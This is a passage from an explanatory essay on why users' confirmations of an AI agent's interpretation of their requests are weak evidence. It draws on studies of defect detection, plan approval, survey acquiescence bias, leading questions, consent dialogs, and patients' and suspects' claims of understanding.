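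Detection also varied greatly from task to task. Nine of 12 people fixed the program that mishandled refunds. Only one of 12 fixed a program that was meant to merge overlapping classes in a timetable but also merged classes that ran back to back. The overall figure of 39% therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Average confidence was above 4 out of 5 for both programs.

Both defects look like misunderstandings, since the agent seems to have taken "overlapping" to include classes that merely touch. But participants compared the program with a brief somebody else had written, so the study measured whether they could tell the work was incorrect. People might find a misreading of their own request easier to spot because they know what they want, or harder because they seldom have a complete written brief.

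Feedback seems to have helped. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their programs had really performed. Participants then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%, mainly because their checks were better targeted and they interpreted the results correctly more often. They may also have improved through practice. Their average confidence on these tasks hardly changed.

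### Listing the agent's assumptions

If people often look in the wrong place, an agent could show them where to look by listing its assumptions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea in the last of three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. All three used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that browses the web and displays a record of its steps.

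In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. They could review and edit its plan before it started and watch it work, but 10 of the 12 completed attempts produced a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated one, and only half of those participants noticed. The agent also assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, although residency could affect the price. Two people noticed, one because the agent raised the question and the other because they happened to be watching.

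This study comes closer than the others to measuring whether people check an agent's interpretation. Three participants noticed that ticket prices varied from day to day. One wanted a calculation based on the average price, one on the highest, and one on weekends only. No answer was correct for all three, so only the person asking could say which assumption was wrong.

For the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new display. It listed the agent's assumptions and the task's requirements, marked each requirement as met, contradicted or unknown, and linked every item to the evidence for it. Participants judged whether the agent's answers to preset questions were correct, using the new display for four answers and the ordinary record of steps for another four. Two of the four answers in each group were wrong.

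Accuracy was only slightly higher with the new display (77%) than with the old one (73%). The reported percentages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The gain came entirely from right answers. Participants accepted all 24 of these with the new display and 22 with the old one. Unlike most studies of AI agents, this one allows a direct estimate of the likelihood ratio. Participants were 2.0 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one with the old display, and 2.2 times as likely with the new one.

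Participants did find errors faster with the new display, taking an average of 230 seconds to correctly reject an answer, compared with 271 seconds with the old one, although the study was too small to rule out chance. But they were also more confident when they wrongly accepted an answer, averaging 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. This may be because the display repeated the agent's own account of its work. If the agent wrongly recorded that a requirement was met, the participant saw a green tick beside it.

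Listing assumptions may still help people catch misunderstandings. The display changed several things at once, so the study can't isolate the effect of the list. It also measured whether people could spot answers that were wrong by a fixed standard, but whether an assumption is right often depends on the person. Three participants disagreed with some of the listed assumptions and would have changed them for a task of their own, but the scoring didn't count that in their favor. Several participants thought the assumptions would be more useful in everyday work than in the experiment. The rise in misplaced confidence is harder to dismiss, because a list that looks complete could also make someone too confident when checking an interpretation.

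### Approving a plan

A plan shows more of an agent's interpretation than any single action does, and it appears before the work starts, when corrections are still easy. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of single permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Approval of a plan may therefore be more informative than approval of a single prompt. Users who reject that many plans are evidently reading at least some of them, while users who approve nearly every prompt might well approve a misreading too.

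Neither figure is a false-confirmation rate, because nobody independently established which plans reflected what the user wanted. People can reject a plan that follows their request exactly, perhaps because they prefer another method or changed their minds after seeing the plan. If people rejected 39% of the plans that reflected what they wanted and 39% of those that didn't, approval would have a likelihood ratio of 1. That seems unlikely, but we can't rule it out from the rejection rate alone.

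He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) studied users who review an agent's plan before it runs. According to Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' summary of the result, involving users in planning doesn't help them trust the agent when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' own second study suggests one reason. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. Participants identified 39% of the wrong answers when they saw the process as a flowchart, compared with 65% when they saw a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks weren't the same for each display, so the size of this difference is uncertain.

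A plan also describes a process, and every step can look reasonable even if the agent has mistaken the goal, as in the file example. Other decisions arise only while the agent works. The agent had no particular reason to mention residents' prices until it reached the aquarium's website, so even a careful user would have found nothing about them in the plan. Approval of a plan is evidence about the choices the plan contains, but much weaker evidence about choices the agent makes later, even if the agent treats them as details of the approved plan.

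### Repeated requests for approval

People tend to pay less attention to a kind of prompt they see repeatedly, an effect called habituation. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *Let the Agent Do It?*, a study of permission decisions, that research on browser warnings and security dialogues has found this. They interviewed 18 software practitioners, surveyed another 115, and concluded that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. They recommend that designers avoid treating a run of approvals as a sign of what the user generally wants, and keep what an agent is allowed to do separate from what the user intended.

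Users may also check less because they have decided that checking isn't worth the effort. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment said they examined an AI's work at first, then left it alone once it seemed to be doing a good job. Unlike habituation, this is a judgement about the AI, and it may be a sensible one, but the user still says yes without having looked.

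Their experiment offers weak evidence that this can happen quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the task right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when they had completed one task with a correct program in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and the tasks differed in difficulty, so the drop may be much smaller than it looks. Across the whole experiment, people caught about 40% of silent defects whether or not they had already encountered a visible failure in that round.

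If success makes users less watchful, their approval will become less informative as agents improve. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent interprets 80% of requests correctly, and its wary users confirm 95% of its right readings and 30% of its wrong ones. A yes then raises the probability that the agent understood from 80% to about 93%. Now suppose a better agent interprets 95% correctly, but its users have relaxed and confirm 80% of its wrong readings. A yes raises the probability only from 95% to about 96%. In 1,000 requests, the better agent makes 50 misreadings instead of 200, but the number users confirm falls only from 60 to 40, because wary users would have caught most of the errors it avoids and relaxed users catch few of those that remain.

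## How does the wording of the question push people toward yes?

Even a user who reads an AI's restatement may say yes partly because of how the AI asks. Survey researchers have studied this problem for decades because they also rely on people's answers to learn what they think. They distinguish acquiescence bias, the tendency to answer "yes", "true" or "agree" whatever the question says, from the effect of leading questions, which suggest a particular answer, whether yes or no. "Is that right?" can produce acquiescence, and adding a reason to agree makes the question leading as well.

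### How to measure acquiescence

Researchers can measure a group's tendency to say yes whatever the statement, even though nobody can tell from a single yes whether the person meant it. They randomly give half the people a statement and the other half its opposite. The two halves should hold much the same beliefs, so if "true" and "false" are the only possible answers, the shares who say "true" to each version should add up to 100%. If 60% say "true" to the statement and 55% say "true" to its opposite, the extra 15 percentage points show that some people would have agreed with either.

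Hill and Roberts (2023), in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, tested opposite versions of 53 questions in six surveys in the United States and China. One statement about the FBI's investigation of Hillary Clinton's emails said that two days before the 2016 election, the FBI's director told Congress that newly found emails had changed his conclusion that she should face no charges. The opposite version said that they had not changed it. People could answer "true", "false" or "not sure". Although calling the first version true expresses the same belief as calling the opposite false, 44% called the first true and only 11% called the opposite false.

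To estimate how many people really held the belief, Hill and Roberts average the two figures, which here gives 27.5%. This assumes that acquiescence adds as many people to one figure as it removes from the other, which they acknowledge is untested. The assumption is doubtful when few people hold the belief, because automatic agreement can then add many people to the first figure but remove only a few from the second. Suppose a third of the respondents called any statement true and everyone else answered sincerely. The 11% who rejected the opposite statement would then all come from the sincere two thirds, so only about 16% of sincere respondents would hold the belief.

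The direction of the bias is much clearer than its size. In 52 of the 53 questions, more people endorsed a claim by agreeing with it than by rejecting its opposite. Hill and Roberts suspect that they phrased the opposite badly in the one exception. A badly phrased opposite can also exaggerate the bias. For example, 64% of people agreed that the FBI's director had alerted Congress to the emails, and only 22% endorsed that claim by rejecting its opposite, but the opposite also said that he "kept to himself". Hill and Roberts found that the average bias was slightly higher for the 35 questions with a clear opposite, which didn't include this one, than for the others. Paying people for accurate answers didn't remove the bias.

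### How much of it comes from careless respondents

Earlier research had found that people with less education acquiesce more, and Hill and Roberts at first reported the same. In 2025 they published a correction. The survey company had recorded the education of 14 people as −3105, a code for a missing answer, and the analysis had treated the code as a real number. With those 14 people removed, more educated people appeared to acquiesce more. The main results did not change.

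Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein, who had found the error, doubted the new result as well. For *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* (2026), they repeated the experiment in August 2025, once on the original survey platform and once with a panel known for better answers. The table is calculated from their results for all three surveys. It counts "not sure" as half an agreement, so without acquiescence each sum would be 100%.

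| Survey | Average agreement with the statement | Average agreement with its opposite | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill and Roberts, 2020 | 59.3% | 55.4% | 114.7% |
| Same platform, 2025 | 56.1% | 55.6% | 111.7% |
| Better panel, 2025 | 52.3% | 52.6% | 104.9% |

The link with education disappeared in the better panel but remained on the original platform, where it was strongest among people who claimed a postgraduate degree. Cruz and colleagues concluded that it came from inattentive respondents and from people who misreported their education to qualify for paid surveys. For a false story about pets being eaten in Springfield, Ohio, the wording shifted responses by nearly 25 points, but only among the supposed postgraduates on the original platform. Even respondents who passed every attention check on that platform showed a weak link with education, so such checks don't fully correct a poor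 sample.

Some customers of an AI agent will approve its questions without reading them, and a false-confirmation rate should include those approvals, even though such careless answers spoil a survey researcher's data. The higher figures in the table are therefore still partly useful for this purpose, although few AI users have a financial reason to lie about who they are.

The sums also allow a rough estimate of how much acquiescence could weaken a confirmation. In the simplest model, a fixed share of people agree with everything and the rest answer correctly. That share equals the amount by which the sum exceeds 100%, so it was about 5% in the better panel and 15% in the original survey. If 15% of an AI's users said yes to any restatement, the likelihood ratio of a yes could be at most 6.7 (1 ÷ 0.15), which could still raise an agent's confidence from 80% to 96%. With 5%, the maximum ratio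 would be 20, and the agent's confidence could reach 99%. Acquiescence of this size therefore matters less than people's failure to notice errors, since participants in several of the choice-blindness experiments let about half of their altered answers stand.

### Agreeing with an account of one's own meaning

The questions in those surveys were mostly about politics, where people often don't know the answer. Cognitive interviews are a closer parallel to an AI's restatement. In these interviews, researchers test a draft questionnaire by asking people how they understood each question. In *Probing in Cognitive Interviews Can Promote Acquiescence*, Conrad, Davis and colleagues (2025) examined whether people would agree that they had understood a question in a way they probably hadn't.

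Conrad and colleagues randomly assigned people to be asked either yes-or-no or open follow-up questions, and analysed 67 of the interviews, 41 with the yes-or-no questions and 26 with the open ones. One draft question asked how important it was that others judge people by their own actions and not by those of their families. In the yes-or-no group, the interviewer followed it with a deliberately unlikely interpretation: "did you think primarily about the judgments of strangers?" In the open group, the interviewer asked people who they had pictured doing the judging, and listed possibilities only if they had trouble answering.

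People asked a yes-or-no question about the unlikely interpretation affirmed it more than five times as often as people asked an open question came up with it themselves. The yes-or-no question also drew out fewer other interpretations, which people in the open-question group offered more than four times as often. An agent that asks only about its own interpretation may likewise get more agreement and hear less about what the user had in mind.

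Some of the extra yeses may have been true, since recognising a thought is easier than recalling it, and people may have had strangers in mind without thinking to mention them. Others may have had nobody in particular in mind and found "strangers" acceptable once they heard it. The interviewers were also asking about a fleeting interpretation of somebody else's question, which is easier to forget than one's own request. The study still gives reason for caution about restatements of what someone meant, because these people agreed with the suggested interpretation even though only they could know what they had thought.

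### Why people agree, and when an AI's user might

*Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*, by Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010), describes three explanations for acquiescence, each with some supporting evidence. These explanations lead to different predictions about someone who has just typed a request and is reading the AI's version of it.

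Some people may agree out of politeness, because disagreeing feels unfriendly. If so, how well they remember their request should make little difference, and they should agree more with an assistant that chats warmly than with a plain form. Politeness towards someone in the room can't fully explain acquiescence, because Hill and Roberts found it in online surveys with no interviewer.

Others may agree out of deference. A questionnaire statement can look like the researcher's own belief, and people who see the researcher as higher in status may go along with it. An AI's restatement is openly its own view of what the user wants, but users have little reason to defer to it about which colours they like or whom they want to invite. They have more reason to defer when it turns their request into technical choices, such as how a database should store customer records. Some people defer more readily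 than others in any setting.

The third explanation is low effort. People who want to get through a questionnaire tend to look for reasons why a statement might be true and stop when they find one. This fits the user in the file example, who thought of old drafts and didn't look for a file the rule should have spared. If this explanation is right, users should rarely agree automatically with a short restatement of something they have just typed, because checking it takes almost no work. They should do so more often when the restatement is long or when they haven't yet decided what they want.

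Low effort and uncertainty best explain why people say yes. Hill and Roberts found more acquiescence in China than in the United States, perhaps because many of the questions Chinese respondents answered were about American politics. Callers to RoomLine, who knew which room and time they wanted, almost never said yes to a wrong value. An AI's user is probably like those callers when confirming a date, and more like the survey respondents when confirming a plan they only half understand.

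### Asking for the answer instead of agreement

Many survey researchers recommend avoiding agree/disagree questions altogether. Instead of asking whether people agree that their health is excellent, they ask people to rate their health from excellent to bad. Saris and colleagues call this an item-specific question because the answer choices describe the subject itself, in this case health.

One argument against the agree/disagree format is that it adds a step. People asked about their health first have to work out how healthy they are, then decide how much they agree with someone else's sentence about it. Disagreement is also ambiguous. Someone who rejects the statement "I am generally a happy person" may be unhappy, may have no strong feelings either way, or may be happy all the time and find "generally" too weak. A no to an AI's restatement is ambiguous too, because it doesn't show which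 part was wrong.

Saris and colleagues compared the two formats in the European Social Survey, a large face-to-face survey. In one experiment across 14 countries, people first answered item-specific questions about how often doctors do things such as discussing a treatment with the patient before deciding on it. About an hour later, random groups saw agree/disagree versions saying that doctors "usually" or "rarely" do so. These repeated measurements let the researchers estimate each format's quality, meaning the share of the variation in answers that reflects differences in people's real opinions.

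| Question about doctors | Item-specific | Agree/disagree, "usually" | Agree/disagree, "rarely" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discuss treatment before deciding | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Treat patients as equals | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Keep the whole truth from patients | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.20 |

The item-specific format was far better for two questions and no better for the third. Saris and colleagues suggest this is because patients don't know how often doctors hide the truth, which a better format can't change. The item-specific format also did better in another experiment, about people's jobs (about 0.8 against 0.6). This time the fixed-scale version came first, so the order of the questions doesn't explain the advantage.

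Lelkes and Weiss (2015), in *Much ado about acquiescence*, found no such advantage for item-specific questions. They compared them with agree/disagree questions in two waves of the 2012 American National Election Study, asking whether ordinary people can influence politics. The two formats were equally reliable and valid, even among the people most likely to acquiesce. Lelkes and Weiss concluded that either the agree/disagree format does little harm or item-specific questions don't solve the problem of acquiescence.

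The two studies used different questions, and the benefit may depend on the subject. Both measured reliability and validity, meaning how well answers separate people with different opinions. If acquiescence raised everybody's agreement by the same amount, it could leave those differences intact while making the total level of agreement badly wrong. *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* similarly describes the inflation of agreement as well known and the effect on relationships between answers as less clear. An AI agent needs something slightly different, because it has to judge how strongly one user's yes indicates that it understood correctly. Inflated agreement is therefore a problem for it even if Lelkes and Weiss are right.

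Offering a choice of answers also has difficulties. In their online appendix, Hill and Roberts describe turning a true-or-false question about "death panels" in Barack Obama's health care law into a multiple-choice question. About 20% of the people who had called the rumour true later chose a different false answer, that the law had nationalised health care, perhaps because it better expressed their dislike of the law. Hill and Roberts found no evidence that multiple choice was better overall. They were more favourable to a method from the 2020 American National Election Study, which shows people a statement and its opposite together and asks which is more likely to be true. Neither answer then counts as agreeing, although people may still favour whichever statement comes first.

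### Questions that lean towards an answer

YouGov, a polling company, tested leading wording in a question about whether the United Kingdom should leave the European Convention on Human Rights. It showed a different version to each of three random groups. One group saw a statement that the country should leave so that it could better control who comes in and out. Another saw a statement that it should remain so that everyone could enjoy legal protection of their rights. The third was asked only whether the country should withdraw or stay.

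| Version | Leave | Stay | Neither answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement with a reason to leave | 38% | 41% | 21% |
| Neutral question | 20% | 48% | 32% |
| Statement with a reason to stay | 21% | 61% | 18% |

Support for leaving nearly doubled when the statement gave a reason for it. Giving a reason to stay had a more limited effect. It raised support for staying by 13 points but barely changed support for leaving, so most of the gain seems to have come from people who would otherwise have given neither answer. Both leading versions also asked people whether they agreed, while the neutral one didn't, so part of the difference may be due to acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content.

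YouGov's other experiment came closer to isolating acquiescence. When YouGov asked people whether they agreed that the government was not doing enough to help Ukraine, 22% agreed. Adding "or disagree" to the question made no real difference (24%). When YouGov instead asked whether the government was doing too little, too much or about the right amount, 17% said too little. Some of that drop may have come from the new middle option. YouGov concluded that acquiescence mattered much less than leading wording. But it chose Ukraine as a subject on which people had firmer opinions, so the two experiments don't compare the two effects fairly.

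Even one word can make a question leading. In English, "some" fits a question that expects a yes, and "any" fits one that expects a no. Heritage, Robinson and colleagues tested this in *Reducing Patients' Unmet Concerns in Primary Care* (2007) with 20 family doctors and 224 patients in the United States. Patients listed their concerns before the visit, so the researchers knew what each one wanted to raise. After a few ordinary visits, the researchers randomly assigned each doctor one of two questions to ask once a patient had explained the main problem. The question was either "Is there something else you want to address in the visit today?" or the same question with "anything" instead of "something".

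Among patients who had listed more than one concern, about 90% said yes when the question used "something", and 53% did when it used "anything". Compared with ordinary visits, the "something" question reduced unmentioned concerns by 78%, while the "anything" question had no statistically reliable effect. Visits didn't become longer, and patients didn't raise more concerns that they hadn't listed beforehand. The leading word "something" therefore seems to have brought out real concerns without creating many new ones.

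This result is useful for AI systems because patients who said yes were admitting that something was missing. An agent can encourage a yes by asking "Is there something I've missed?" instead of the common closing question "Is there anything else I should know?", which encourages a no. However, the patients had written their concerns down shortly before they were asked. A user may not have noticed the constraint that the agent missed, and rewording the question can't bring out a concern the user doesn't have in mind.

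### Why a summary invites agreement

Conversation analysts, who study recordings of ordinary talk in detail, found that people tend to agree even without a leading word. Heritage and Watson (1979), in *Formulations as Conversational Objects*, examined what happens when one person sums up what another has said. They called this summary a formulation. The person giving it keeps some of what the speaker said, leaves out some, and changes some, but presents the result as the speaker's own point.

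The speaker then has to confirm or reject the summary, and Heritage and Watson argued that rejecting it is harder. Confirming it lets the conversation continue on that basis, while rejecting it calls into question whether the two people have understood each other so far, and they may have to go back over what they thought was settled.

People usually soften a rejection. Pomerantz (1984), in *Agreeing and Disagreeing with Assessments*, showed that agreement tends to come quickly and plainly, while disagreement often comes after a pause, a "well", or some partial agreement. An immediate "Yes" and a delayed "…yeah, I suppose" both confirm a summary in words, but a listener will hear reluctance in the second. A good listener responds to the pause by revising the summary before the other person has to object.

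Text chat removes many of the signs of reluctance that a listener could notice in speech. The agent receives a finished message and usually doesn't see the user hesitate, or type an objection and delete it. A timestamp records a delay, but the user may have been reading carefully or doing something else. Typed replies can still include hedges, and an agent should treat "sure, I guess" as weaker evidence than "yes, exactly". An "approve" button gives the user no way to hedge. This account of chat is inferred from research on speech, and typing may also make some objections easier, because the user doesn't have to interrupt anyone.

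### The design of consent dialogs

The wording of buttons also affects how people answer. In *Trained to Accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell showed a consent dialog to about 80,000 users of online privacy software. They randomly varied its design, including how polite the text was and whether the button labels made clear that the choice was voluntary.

Fewer people consented when the dialog asked politely or made the choice look voluntary, although research on face-to-face requests had suggested that politeness would raise consent. Böhme and Köpsell suggest that years of software licence agreements have trained people to click "accept" on anything that looks like one, and that fewer people agreed out of habit when the dialog looked less familiar. More than half of the participants answered in under eight seconds, too little time to read the whole text.

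The experiment suggests that a design can get more approvals by getting users to think less, but it can't show how much a click reveals about what each user wanted, because nobody knew which users would have consented after careful thought. If a developer tests several versions of an approval button and keeps the one users accept most often, they may be choosing the version whose approvals are least informative. A better test would include some plans known to be wrong and compare how often users reject them with each version.

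### Four wordings of one check

In the file example, where the user meant "old" to refer to drafts that a later version had replaced, the agent could check its interpretation in any of the following ways. The predictions in the middle column are inferred from the studies in the last column, which tested survey questions, interviews and medical visits, not questions from an AI.

| The agent's question | Predicted effect | Basis for the prediction |
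|---|---|---|
| "To free up space, I'll delete every file that nobody has changed in the past year. OK?" | The reason attracts a yes from users who haven't thought about the rule | YouGov's leading statements |
| "I'll delete every file that nobody has changed in the past year. Is that right?" | The rule is visible, but yes is still the easier answer | Hill and Roberts; Conrad and colleagues |
| "By 'old', do you mean unchanged for a year, or replaced by a later version?" | Neither answer counts as agreement, and the user can pick the intended meaning | Saris and colleagues, with the doubts of Lelkes and Weiss |
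| "I'll delete every file that nobody has changed in the past year. Is there something among them you want to keep?" | A tendency to say yes now leads to an objection | The trial with "something" and "anything" |

The first wording also mentions saving space, which the user never asked for, and a yes to the whole sentence doesn't show whether the user shares that goal. The second wording leaves out this reason, which is probably an improvement with no drawback.

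The third would work very well here, but only because the agent happened to think of the right alternative. If it had offered "unchanged for a year" and "unchanged for two years", the user might have picked one without noticing that both were wrong. Adding "or something else" would help a user who already knows what they mean. An agent that can name the user's real meaning as an alternative already understands much of the request.

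With the fourth wording, a user who answers yes without thinking gets a follow-up question about which files to keep, which is much less harmful than having a contract deleted. The question also directs attention to exceptions, which low-effort checking tends to miss. But it leaves "old" undefined, and a user who doesn't remember that the contract is in the folder could sincerely say no. It could also fail if the user habitually clicks past the agent's messages and the agent treats anything other than a yes as permission.

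Developers could measure acquiescence in their own product with the survey researchers' method, by randomly asking users either "Is that right?" or "Is that wrong?" after the same kinds of restatement. If 90% said yes to the first question and 20% said yes to the second, the total would exceed 100% by 10 points, suggesting that about one user in ten agrees with whatever the agent asks. Developers wouldn't need to know what any user meant, but for the same reason they would miss the user in the file example, who would sincerely have said yes to the first question and no to the second.

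## Are stressed or deferential people more likely to agree?

Doctors and police officers often have to take people's word that they have understood what they were told, and researchers can check such claims against a medical chart or a legal text. These people are often anxious and talking to someone with power over them. However, they are judging whether they have understood someone else's message, while an AI's user judges whether the AI has understood theirs, so the results apply only partly to user confirmations.

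### Patients who said they understood

Engel, Heisler and colleagues interviewed 140 emergency patients, or the people caring for them, after they had left the hospital (*Patient Comprehension of Emergency Department Care and Instructions*, 2009). Participants rated how well they understood the diagnosis, the treatment, what to do at home and when to come back. The researchers compared what participants could recall with the patient's chart. Of the participants, 78% had gaps in at least one of the four areas, and 51% had gaps in two or more. About a third of the gaps concerned care after the visit.

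When participants had a gap in their understanding, they perceived any difficulty only 20% of the time, so they seemed satisfied in about 80% of these cases. Even if everyone who understood completely reported no difficulty, "I understand" would have a likelihood ratio of at most 1.25 (1 ÷ 0.8). A doctor who thought a patient had a 50% chance of having understood should raise that to at most 56% after hearing "I understand."

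An admission of difficulty is probably much more informative than a confirmation. If 5% of people who fully understood reported difficulty (an invented figure), an admission would divide the odds that someone had understood by four.

Engel and colleagues counted a gap whenever someone's answer didn't match the chart completely, so some of these participants may have understood well enough for practical purposes. A chart can also include things that nobody told the patient. *Patient understanding of discharge instructions in the emergency department* (Sheikh, Brezar and colleagues, 2018) addressed both problems. Medical students watched doctors send home 100 patients in Ottawa, wrote down what the doctors said, and questioned the patients as soon as the doctor left the room. Two doctors then graded the answers, using "poor" for a misunderstanding that could lead to harm.

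| Subject | Patients whose doctor gave no instructions | Any gap, among patients who got instructions | Poor or no understanding, among patients who got instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 2% | 47% | 29% |
| Treatment | 14% | 70% | 33% |
| Follow-up | 14% | 55% | 24% |
| When to return to hospital | 20% | 91% | 64% |

Some apparent misunderstandings in chart studies therefore occur because the doctor left something out, and many others are harmless. But on every subject, about a quarter or more of the patients had misunderstood something important minutes after hearing it. Musso, Perret and Sanders also used observers in *Patients' comprehension of their emergency department encounter*, and found that many patients did not understand information their doctors had given them.

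People who understand less don't necessarily claim to understand less. Hvidt, Madsen and colleagues (2013), in *Impaired comprehension of diagnostic procedures and medication instructions*, questioned 102 patients leaving a short-stay hospital unit in Denmark. For each subject, at least about 88% said they understood it, and patients aged 65 or over were as confident as younger ones. Yet 54% of the older patients could recall their medication instructions correctly, compared with 78% of the younger ones.

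*Examining patient comprehension of emergency department discharge instructions* (2015) compared 75 patients' ratings of their own understanding with doctors' assessments. The overall correlation was weak (0.22) and could have been due to chance. Surprisingly, it was higher among patients with less than four years of college (0.34) than among those with more than 16 years of education (about zero). With so few patients, this difference may also be due to chance, but the study doesn't support the idea that only poorly educated people overestimate what they have understood.

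### Suspects who said they understood

Before questioning a suspect, police in England and Wales must recite a 37-word caution. They tell the suspect that he or she doesn't have to say anything, that staying silent about something later relied on in court may harm the defence, and that anything said may become evidence. The middle part is difficult because it means that using a right may count against the suspect.

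In *Understanding of the current police caution (England and Wales) among suspects*, Fenner, Gudjonsson and Clare (2002) tested 30 suspects at a police station and 24 people at a job centre in the same area. They presented the caution as the police would and asked whether people had understood it. Fifty-two of the 54 said they had understood it fully, but none of them had.

Nobody fully understood the caution at that point, so the study can't show how often people who do understand it say yes. But 96% of those who didn't understand it said yes, so even if everyone who understood it said yes, the likelihood ratio of a yes would be at most 1.04.

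Full understanding is a demanding standard, and someone who understood only the right to silence would have failed it. The wording of the caution was also to blame, since only six of the 54 showed they understood all of it even under the best conditions the researchers could arrange. Clare, Gudjonsson and Harari (1998) had already found, in *Understanding of the current police caution (England and Wales)*, that only about one in ten members of the general population could explain the caution when they took it one sentence at a time. The 37-word version had replaced a 60-word draft that proved too complicated, but Clare and colleagues found the shorter one no easier to explain.

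Similar failures occur in real interviews. In *An analysis of how the police 'caution' is presented to juvenile suspects*, Sim and Lamb (2018) studied 38 cautions from 31 interviews with young suspects in England. The suspects often claimed to understand the caution but couldn't show it when asked. Some officers explained the caution incorrectly, so they might not have recognised a wrong explanation from a suspect.

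LCCSA's *It's only 37 words long*, an article from a solicitors' association, warns that courts may later give weight to the assertion that everyone understood because nobody said otherwise. A company uses similar reasoning when it defends an AI agent's mistake by pointing to the user's approval. The approval may establish that the agent had permission, but not that the user understood what the agent was about to do.

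### Unaware, reluctant or unable to check

A person may say yes to something wrong because they don't know they have misunderstood, because they know but would rather not say so, or because they can't check it. The text may be too technical for them to check, or they may be too tired to hold it in mind.

These causes need different remedies. Telling people that questions are welcome helps those who are reluctant to speak, but not those who see no problem to ask about. People who can't follow the restatement need a simpler one, or help from someone who can follow it. Of the four steps to an objection, reluctance interferes with reporting an error, while the other two causes mostly interfere with detecting it.

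Most of Engel's patients seem to have been unaware that they hadn't understood. They gave their ratings to research interviewers rather than to the doctor who had treated them, so they had less reason to pretend. Some may still have pretended out of embarrassment.

Other research shows that people do hide confusion they know about. For *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information* (2018), Levy, Scherer and colleagues surveyed 4,510 American adults in two online panels. In the panel with an average age of 36, 32% said they had at some time avoided telling a health professional that they didn't understand instructions. In the other, with an average age of 61, 24% said so. More said they had kept quiet about disagreeing with a recommendation (46% and 31%, respectively).

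The survey asked whether people had ever hidden their confusion from a health professional, which makes the behaviour sound more common than it may be. Suppose everyone had seen a health professional 50 times and had the same chance of hiding their confusion each time. A chance of less than 1% per visit would be enough for 28% to have done it at least once. The rate would be higher if we counted only visits where people were confused, but we can't tell from the survey how much higher.

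Levy and colleagues also asked why people had withheld information, whether about instructions, diet, medication or something else. In the younger panel, people said they hadn't wanted to seem a difficult patient (51% of cases), take up more time (45%) or look stupid (38%). Users have little reason to worry about wasting an AI's time, but looking stupid may still matter to those whose employer can read the conversation or who dislike admitting confusion.

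### Patients who wouldn't disagree

In *Communicating With Physicians About Medical Decisions* (2012), Adams, Elwyn and colleagues asked 1,340 patients over 40 to imagine choosing a treatment for heart disease, where the right choice depended on what the patient preferred. Of these patients, 93% said they would ask questions and 94% said they would discuss their preferences, but only 14% said they would speak up if they disagreed with the doctor's recommendation.

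Most of them (79%) felt capable of disagreeing, but only 14% thought it was socially acceptable and only 15% thought it would lead to a good outcome. Of those who wouldn't disagree, 47% feared that the doctor would see them as difficult, and 52% worried that it might interfere with getting the care they wanted.

The 14% figure depends partly on the scoring. Adams and colleagues counted only people who averaged at least 5 on a seven-point scale, so the other 86% may include people who were undecided. The scenario was also imaginary. But more than 90% of people met the same threshold for each of the other two intentions, so the reluctance was specific to disagreement.

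Age, education and income didn't predict who would stay silent. *Authoritarian physicians and patients' fear of being labeled 'difficult' among key obstacles* (Frosch, May and colleagues, 2012) reports on focus groups with 48 people in the San Francisco Bay Area. Even relatively affluent and well-educated participants felt they had to defer to their doctors, although they wanted to share in the decisions. Deference in these studies seems to come more from the situation than from the type of person.

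An AI's user is in a much stronger position than the patients, who were imagining a disagreement about medicine with an expert who controlled their treatment. A user who tells an agent "no, that's not what I meant" is the authority on what they meant and usually risks nothing by saying so. The closest parallel to the patients is a user who needs the agent's help and suspects that its technical plan is wrong. Like the patients, this user may find it easier to ask a question than to object. If a user responds to a plan by asking "will this affect the old accounts?", the agent should therefore consider that the user may have found a mistake.

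### Giving way under pressure

Gisli Gudjonsson, who worked on both studies of adults and the caution, is a forensic psychologist who had earlier devised a test of how easily people give way under questioning. The Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale works like this:

1. The examiner reads out a short story and asks the person to recall it.
2. The examiner asks 20 questions about the story, 15 of which are misleading. The number of misleading suggestions the person accepts is called Yield.
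3. The examiner says firmly that the person has made mistakes and must try to be more accurate, however well they have done, and repeats the questions. The number of answers the person changes is called Shift.

A high Yield score can come from poor memory of the story, since a person who has forgotten a detail can't check the suggestion against it. Shift more closely measures the effect of pressure, although someone who is unsure may also reasonably reconsider after being told they were wrong. Gudjonsson distinguished both from compliance, which is going along with something without believing it.

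An agent could accidentally put users through a mild version of the third step. If a user rejects its interpretation and the agent defends it and asks again, a yes the second time may show only that the user has given up, in which case the first answer is better evidence. The comparison is limited because people taking the test are recalling a story they have just heard, and most users know what they want better than those people remember the story. The comparison fits best when users are unsure what they want, or when the agent sounds as though it knows more about the task than they do.

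### Interviews with people with intellectual disabilities

In 1981 Carol Sigelman and colleagues reported that people with intellectual disabilities often answered yes to both a question and its opposite. Sigelman's team doubted that yes-or-no questions could give valid answers in such interviews. Either-or questions reduced the problem, though people then tended to pick the second option. Pictures of the choices reduced that tendency.

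The apparent bias was usually attributed to the people themselves, for instance to a wish to please. In the 1990s, conversation analysts who examined recordings of quality-of-life assessments argued that the test-like interviews probably produced much of it. For example, when an interviewer repeats or rephrases a question that somebody has already answered, the person may reasonably conclude that the first answer was unacceptable and try another, which looks like self-contradiction on a score sheet.

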